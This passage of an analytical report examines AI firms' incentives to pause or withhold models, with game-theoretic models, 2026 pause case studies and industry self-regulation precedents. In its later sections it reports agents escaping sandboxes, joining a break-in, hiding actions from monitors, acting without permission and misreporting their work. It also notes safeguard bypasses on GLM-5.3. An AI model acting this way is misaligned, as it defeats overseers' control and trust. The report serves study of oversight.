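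Askell and her co-authors think customers, courts and regulators together keep drug companies from competing by neglecting safety. They expected the same pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a disaster could cost more than the company can pay. Regulators may also lack the expertise, and companies can move to another country.

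Companies that compete repeatedly have another reason to cooperate, since a rival can retaliate when the next model is ready. Askell and colleagues warn that this reason weakens if AI advances so fast that one lead could decide the contest. Close competition also makes cooperation harder, because it makes a small head start more valuable.

Fear of a disaster can also change companies' incentives. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, a release by either company or both exposes each to an expected loss of D. Releasing alone is now worth 4 − D, holding back alone −D, and both releasing 1 − D. If D is greater than 1, holding back is better whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is above 1 ÷ D. That chance must be above 50% if the loss is 2, but only above 1% if the loss is 100. However large the loss, a company that is certain its rival will release still gains 1 by releasing as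 well, because it faces the same expected loss either way.

Economic models differ on whether a company would stop if its rival did. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep developing regardless of each other when the danger is low, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players fear coming second so much that they continue however large the shared catastrophe would be.

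Much depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that learn this immediately always stop by a certain point, because the first to stop knows that the other will notice and follow. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. But finding out faster can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause while safety research catches up and then start again. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest abilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival responds. AI companies can hide new abilities in models they use only internally.

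### A race between several teams

Companies also choose how careful to be, and there are more than two of them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
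- The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team, so at an enmity of 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If nobody knows any team's skill, even their own, each team chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, that is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

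| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them. It also rises when μ is lower, because skill then matters less and a team gains more by neglecting safety. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when no one knows any team's skill. If all skill levels are known, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by its enmity, so a leader that discovers a close rival takes more risks.

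The model also gives a rough idea of what one team achieves by dropping out. When enmity is 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' skill, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams leaves. If one of two leaves, it falls from 50% to zero, because the remaining team has no rival. When teams know each other's skill, the effect depends on which team leaves. If the runner-up stops, the leader has a longer lead and can be more careful, but if the leader stops, the danger depends on how close the next two teams are.

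These percentages come from a model in which all the teams choose once, at the same time, so none can respond when another slows down. They are not forecasts for real companies. The teams' inability to respond is why Armstrong and colleagues can find that information is harmful while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps. A company may hurry if it learns how close its rival is, but it may stop if it learns that its rival has stopped, and an inspector might reveal both facts.

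*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption of the race model, that a disaster is equally bad for every team. A company might suffer much less from a cyberattack carried out with its AI system than the hospital that was attacked. The race model also has a finishing line, while real companies may keep competing indefinitely. And because every team in it has the same values, it can't be used to predict what happens when an unusually careful company leaves the race, which is the case that worries Anthropic.

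### Why one mistaken developer is enough

Even a careful, well-meaning rival can undo everyone else's restraint. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants to do what is best for the world and any member can act alone.

Suppose five developers have each built a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release its model. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 65%. In general, if N developers each have a chance p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

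The developer who releases a system is the one with the most favourable estimate of the outcome, and that estimate is especially likely to be too high. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

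Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or defer to the group. In one version of their model, the required benefit is about half the size of a typical error when two people could act, and equal to a typical error when four could. Voting is very effective in the example of the five developers, because the chance that at least three of them are wrong at once is below 1%.

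However, a majority can suppress something valuable. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. When a plan needs everybody's consent, a single mistaken refusal can also block it. If five companies must all agree to a worthwhile pause, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 41% chance of failing.

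The 41% figure holds only if the developers make their mistakes independently. AI companies run similar tests and read the same research, so they probably share some errors. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were. But they all profit from releasing, which probably raises the 10% itself. A company that wants to release a model when four others have held back similar ones should at least find out why.

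### How much time a withheld release buys

A company that holds back a model can delay harm even if a rival will eventually release something similar. The delay lasts until the people the company is worried about can get the same ability elsewhere. Open-weight models are a useful guide to when that will happen, because anyone can run them and remove their safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best public closed model (one whose weights its developer keeps private) first reached the score of today's best open model. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days, and the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The 64-day figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to hold back, because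 everyone gained the ability on the day the weights came out. Several earlier open models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October, found a larger gap in cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that the lag in cyber ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this estimate has broadly held since.

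None of these figures directly measures how long a company could keep an ability scarce by withholding a model, because they all start from released models. A withheld model might stay ahead for longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open model matches it in June, Raschka's method gives a lag of three months, but the company had the ability five months before the open model did. Withholding a model can also slow rivals, since they can't study it or train their own models on its answers.

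The delay could also be shorter. Another closed developer may be only weeks behind and may release its model to the public long before an open one is available. Keeping the weights private would let that developer block some misuse, but only if its safeguards work. News that a model exists can encourage others to build one, as happened with GPT-2. The lag in one dangerous skill may also differ from the lag in average test scores, as the cyber estimates show.

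### What defenders can do with the time

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave selected organisations time to use it to look for flaws in important software before a comparable open model was available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report for Anthropic, says they found more than 10,000. The comparable open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was available by late September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

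So someone else did deploy, with much weaker safeguards, but defenders had several months to work before that happened. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its decision as a success, and the number of flaws found doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Defenders still have to fix each flaw and get the fix to users.

Publishing a software repair can create danger because it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. The AI model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on Firefox users from repairs that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered, at a computing cost of about $1,000. To benefit fully from a head start, defenders therefore need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

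How people use the delay matters. For example, suppose a new ability does 1 unit of harm a month until defenders are ready, defenders need eight months with the model to prepare, and a rival will release an equivalent model in four months.

| What the first company does | Months of exposure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Releases to everyone now | 8 | 8 |
| Gives it only to defenders for four months | 4 | 4 |
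| Gives it to nobody for four months | 8, starting later | 8 |

Silently withholding a model only postpones the harm when rivals continue, unless people can prepare without the model. Whether they can depends on the danger. Hospitals can practise working without computers before anyone releases a better hacking model, but programmers can't repair a flaw that nobody has found. Some harms have no quick remedy, and for those even a year's delay might not be enough.

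### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a careful company can also change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls this the "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy published safety methods, and competition for staff and customers pushes them to adopt responsible practices. Anthropic would then reduce the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own.

Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them attracted by some responsible practice. Amodei asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

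New staff and customers would raise the payoff for holding back alone in both games. If it rose from 0 to 1.5, holding back would always be better in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back would be better only if the rival released, because releasing while the rival held back would still have a payoff of 4. One company might then hold back while the other released.

The recruitment effect is plausible, but Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the practices that spread. Other companies did publish safety frameworks after Anthropic's in 2023, but governments had also asked for them at the Seoul summit. Practices that risk little revenue probably spread more easily, because a company can adopt them to attract recruits without losing much, as when it publishes a report. Anthropic's promise to pause risked far more revenue, and the company withdrew it when it couldn't count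 on rivals to match it.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so he considers this a bad trade. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which could mislead other companies about what recruits value.

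Amodei also has an interest in this argument, because his company grows richer by staying in front and the race to the top makes staying in front part of its safety work. He may still be right, but his interest is a good reason to want evidence from outside Anthropic. It would help to know which practices rivals adopted at real expense, and whether they would have adopted them anyway. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

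### One company pausing alone

A company that pauses stops adding danger through new models of its own, whatever its rivals do. If it is the leader, it may also slow the whole field for a while. Because pausing is expensive, it is stronger evidence of the company's fears than a speech would be. In a stag hunt, where each company would prefer to pause if it were sure the others would, a visible pause could be enough to persuade a rival that was waiting for assurance to pause too.

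Whether rivals follow probably depends on the reason the company gives. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it could point to a specific ability that outsiders understood. If a company paused because of a general worry and resumed a few months later without having solved anything, its next warning might be less convincing. A company would be more persuasive if it published its evidence and let outsiders check both the evidence and the pause.

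The strongest reason against pausing alone is that the company may lose its influence before anyone follows. With less revenue it can afford less computing power for safety research, and its best researchers may leave for companies still building new models. Investors also add pressure not to pause. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI shares had fallen after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. A short pause avoids most of these losses but may achieve less.

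Users also lose the help a withheld model could have given, for example to a doctor with a difficult diagnosis or a programmer with a security problem. But if a rival offers a similar model, most users can switch to it. It is therefore hard to argue both that a pause deprives people of great benefits and that it is pointless because rivals will supply the same thing.

The imaginary release described earlier, which had no safeguards, brought 10 units of benefit and 20 of expected harm. Suppose that 80% of its users, good and bad, would switch to a rival's identical model. If harm rises in proportion to use, pausing loses 2 units of benefit and avoids 4 units of harm. Pausing is still worthwhile, but achieves much less than it would without the rival. If a single determined attacker could cause the whole disaster, however, that attacker would use the rival's model, and the pause would avoid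 almost no harm while honest users still lost 2 units of benefit. The pause could even increase the expected harm if the rival's safeguards were worse.

Competition with China makes many people in the American industry reluctant to slow down. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model is about three months behind, so the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November equals almost half of the gap. But other American companies can continue while one pauses, so the United States would lose much less of its lead than that company would. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against a national pause than against a pause by one firm. Competition with China would matter more to the case for a single firm's pause if that firm were far ahead of every other American developer.

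*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a country's own interests, arguing that it increases the risk of catastrophe, that the prize may be smaller than people expect, and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. People who favour racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country should go faster whatever its opponent does. If the paper is right, slowing down may also make the opponent less anxious to hurry. It might not if the opponent wants to lead regardless, and the paper's argument can't establish what the Chinese government would do.

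Amodei opposes a pause but doesn't think competition with China rules out slowing down. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's essay, the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. One of those ways is to restrict exports of advanced chips, which only a government can do.

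## How AI companies have kept their commitments

AI companies have made many promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have tried to score how well the companies have kept them. The scores mostly measure what companies publish about themselves. Better evidence of restraint comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training and OpenAI cancelled a release.

### What companies promised governments

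In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the US government, and nine more signed over the next year. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, they would:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, which is known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and leaks
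4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
7. do research on risks to society
8. help to build AI that addresses problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments is a promise to hold a model back. A company could find a serious danger, describe it in a public report and release the model anyway.

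Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep the risks from its models below them. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025.

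The most relevant promise is in the Seoul text, which lets each company choose its own threshold. A company can easily keep the promise by setting the threshold very high or describing it so loosely that nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Some companies also missed the deadline for publishing their frameworks. Twenty companies eventually signed, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

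### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most thorough check so far. The eight commitments were worded too loosely to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The seventh, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

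The researchers collected what each company had published by the end of 2024 and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers then independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

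The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the scores depend quite heavily on judgement. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the overall range is wide:

| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
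| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents before the researchers stopped collecting them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices were already closer to what the commitments required. If so, the commitments may have had little effect on what the companies did.

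Companies did worst on the White House commitment to protect model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This commitment is the one most closely connected with holding a model back, since a leak would let others use a model the company had chosen not to release.

However, a zero may only mean that a company said nothing. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reports, the signatories had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. They also have good reason not to describe their security in detail, since doing so could help a thief. Some of the 11 build few models of their own and so have little to protect. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that the others could safely have said more.

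High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that generate either, and mostly passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

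All 16 companies described what their models can do, but they would presumably have done this anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let one of its institutes test their models.

A dispute about Google shows that it can be hard to tell when a company has broken a vague promise. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. In August, according to TIME, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March version experimental, so by its account the full release had not yet happened. But the public could already use the model, and any danger would have been the same under either label.

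### Scores for the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Their evaluation, from the French non-profit SaferAI, uses 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who is responsible for them.

The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve frameworks would score 52%, so every company could improve considerably by copying its rivals but would still fall far short of the researchers' standard.

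Almost none of the companies quantified how much risk they would accept or specified the level of capability at which they would pause development. At Seoul they had agreed to set limits and to stop if they could not stay below them. Most had therefore published the framework they promised without defining when they would have to stop.

These percentages measure how well a company has written its rules, while Wang and colleagues measured how far its publications show that it followed some earlier ones. The lower numbers therefore don't show that conduct got worse. A company could ignore an excellent framework or be careful despite having a poor one. The SaferAI scores also predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause.

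In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts graded eight companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The index relies more on expert opinion than the other two studies do, and the institute has long argued for stricter regulation, but the index's ranking of the leading companies is similar to that of Wang and colleagues.

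### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 outsiders had some actual restraint to examine. Two companies announced four pauses:

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra had Critical cyber ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with some other work on hold for longer | OpenAI |
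| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the live internet during training | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | At most 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests | Some cyber tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some work still on hold in September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | No particular incident, according to Amodei | Pre-training of its next-generation model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

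Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI prevented frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs were continuing, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved.

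OpenAI said the stricter security had led to "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much research it had lost. It released GPT-6 Astra just over two weeks after the announcement.

The new monitoring that helped OpenAI resume training relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

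Outsiders learned much more about the incident than about the pause. OpenAI gave data to two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. This record covers what the agents did in July, so it cannot show whether a training run stopped in August.

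**OpenAI in September.** The second pause, which had clearer conditions, followed the incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and paused the rest of the work later, so the wider pause was shorter than 11 days. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences.

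OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from the computers that confined them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents found ways out of well-protected virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October, when Reuters reported it in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

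In one of these discoveries, the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers then released updated versions and published a public record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's account that it tested its defences seriously, though it does not show that the defences now work.

METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the groups had not verified the fixes.

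News reports differ on how much Anthropic paused in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports a narrower pause. It says Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. It also says the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Axios' account is more detailed and safer to rely on.

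Anthropic used the time to secure those settings and to install monitoring that runs while a model is acting. It blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet criteria before returning to its usual work. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. This is better evidence of sacrifice than a statement of concern, because engineers can't build products to sell while they are fixing security.

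The public learned of the pause around early September, and by then most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Anthropic said it would work with METR on an independent review. As with OpenAI, outsiders could study what had gone wrong, but they had to rely on the company's account of what it had stopped and when.

In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pre-training as the delay began, so outsiders can compare its plan with what it says in January. But nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have begun training, so it is hard to tell how much of the six weeks is really delay.

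Most of these pauses were to fix problems after an accident. A safety framework is supposed to make a company stop when tests show a danger, before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's August measures only partly met that standard, because Astra's test results and the break-in both contributed to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

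OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time, which made it less likely that either would fall behind the other. This looks like the stag hunt described above, in which each company prefers to hold back if its rival does. Nolan suggests that the two were competing to appear more careful, which would fit Amodei's race to the top. However, they had suffered similar incidents within weeks of each other, so each might have paused even if the other had not.

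### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while the September training pause was still in force, OpenAI separately announced that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Zeff (2026) treated this as a cancellation in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, while Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

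OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, but cancelled it and put its effort into later models. It published the safety report for the next version, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. Customers therefore got a better model at most about seven weeks later than they would have got GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*, by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

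The model had not crossed a new capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue without asking permission. She said it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

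This is probably the clearest case of restraint in the record. The model was finished, more capable than its predecessors and weeks from launch, and OpenAI stopped the release because of its own tests. But the company also had commercial reasons to stop it, since a model that misreports its work and goes beyond its instructions is a bad product and may harm paying customers first. A harder test of restraint would be a model that customers liked and that mainly endangered other people, such as one that followed every instruction perfectly, including a criminal's.

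OpenAI also announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it was useful to appear responsible. The company therefore gained something from the announcement as well as losing some weeks of sales, though this does not show that its safety concerns were insincere.

Independent experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but did not want to rely on the company to make the same choice again. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not remove the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody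 would expect a carmaker to sell. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to do harm.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other dangerous industries have regulated themselves for much longer, and researchers have studied the results over many years. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing accidents and reducing pollution. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections, and the association expelled no members for failing to comply.

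King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants, taken from a government register in which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business, so that large plants didn't look worse simply because they produced more.

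The companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies that did not, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little.

Companies chose whether to join, which weakens this comparison. A company that joined because it expected trouble reducing its emissions might have improved slowly whether or not it joined. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used statistical methods to separate the effect of membership from pre-existing differences between members and non-members. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Both studies measured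 routine emissions, so they do not show whether the programme prevented accidents like the one at Bhopal.

The association later required outside certification of its members' management systems. The original design, like the White House commitments, had no inspectors or penalties. The case suggests caution about the scores above, since a company can improve its reputation by signing a promise without changing its conduct.

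### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry set up a stricter system. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and all of them joined. Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), using industry documents and interviews with people in the industry. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could lead the public to demand that all of them close.

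INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, watches people work for about two weeks, and INPO then rates the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but announces them by company at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers whose companies could suffer from an accident there. The industry's insurer also uses the ratings when it sets premiums.

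INPO criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner resisted and the criticism had little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe report on the company's management, and the top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had its greatest effect after the regulator closed the plant, which INPO had no power to do.

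Safety improved considerably in INPO's first decade or so. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s about one. Frequent shutdowns are a sign of faulty equipment or poor operation, though a shutdown is not itself an accident. It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined, Rees had no non-members to compare with members. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that INPO made reactors safer.

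INPO still probably did better, and the differences between the two programmes help to explain why:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the company itself | Visiting teams with staff from other operators | Mostly the company itself, with some outside evaluators |
| Who learns the results | Mainly the company and its association | The other chief executives and the insurer | Whoever reads what the company publishes |
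| What a bad result costs | Very little | Embarrassment, higher premiums and sometimes an executive's job | Some reputation, and perhaps customers |

INPO's secret ratings put more pressure on a company than Responsible Care's public principles did. Publication matters less than whether someone who can penalise the company learns the truth. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish evidence for their promises in a form outsiders can verify. The nuclear example suggests that this would work best if insurers, large customers or a regulator acted on the evidence.

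Like nuclear operators, frontier AI companies are few, and an accident at one can damage them all, as the incidents of the summer did. But most American electricity companies of the 1980s were regional monopolies, so an operator lost no customers by showing a visitor from another company how its plant worked. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, so either would be reluctant to let the other's engineers watch its training runs for two weeks. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need inspectors who do not work for a rival.

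### Restraint that outsiders cannot see

All the announced pauses above come from two companies. Others may not have stopped anything, or may have stopped something without announcing it. Researchers who count announcements will miss companies that privately decided against a dangerous experiment and companies that ignored a warning but caused no harm, so they cannot calculate how often companies hold back when they should.

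Companies also have reasons both to publicize their restraint and to keep quiet about it, so a pause can get more or less attention than it deserves. An announcement can impress regulators and recruits, which might lead a company to exaggerate a small pause. It can also look like boasting about how powerful a model is. According to thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, when OpenAI took a misbehaving internal model offline in the summer, it did not share its report through its official account because it feared that people would see it as hype.

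The record also includes few cases in which a company gave up much by holding back. Accepting a pause shows that a company was willing to give up at least what it lost by pausing. Losing two weeks of reinforcement learning, or going seven weeks without a new product, is a fairly small loss for a company that expects to release another model within months. In each case, the company could also expect to resume before a rival had built a decisive lead.

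Anthropic's decision in February gives some idea of the other end of the range. The company withdrew a promise that might have required it to stop for years while rivals continued. Neither company has yet faced a choice between those extremes, such as whether to delay a model for six months when it looks safe but they aren't sure, and a competitor is selling an equally capable one.

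## Boards, outside evaluators and industry agreements

If a company has to choose between a long delay and a risky release, its board could overrule its executives, employees could object, outside evaluators could warn about the risks, or rivals could agree to wait too. None of this requires a new law. Whether these checks work depends on who has the power to stop a release, what they know about the model, and what happens to a company that ignores them.

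### Anthropic's trust and founders

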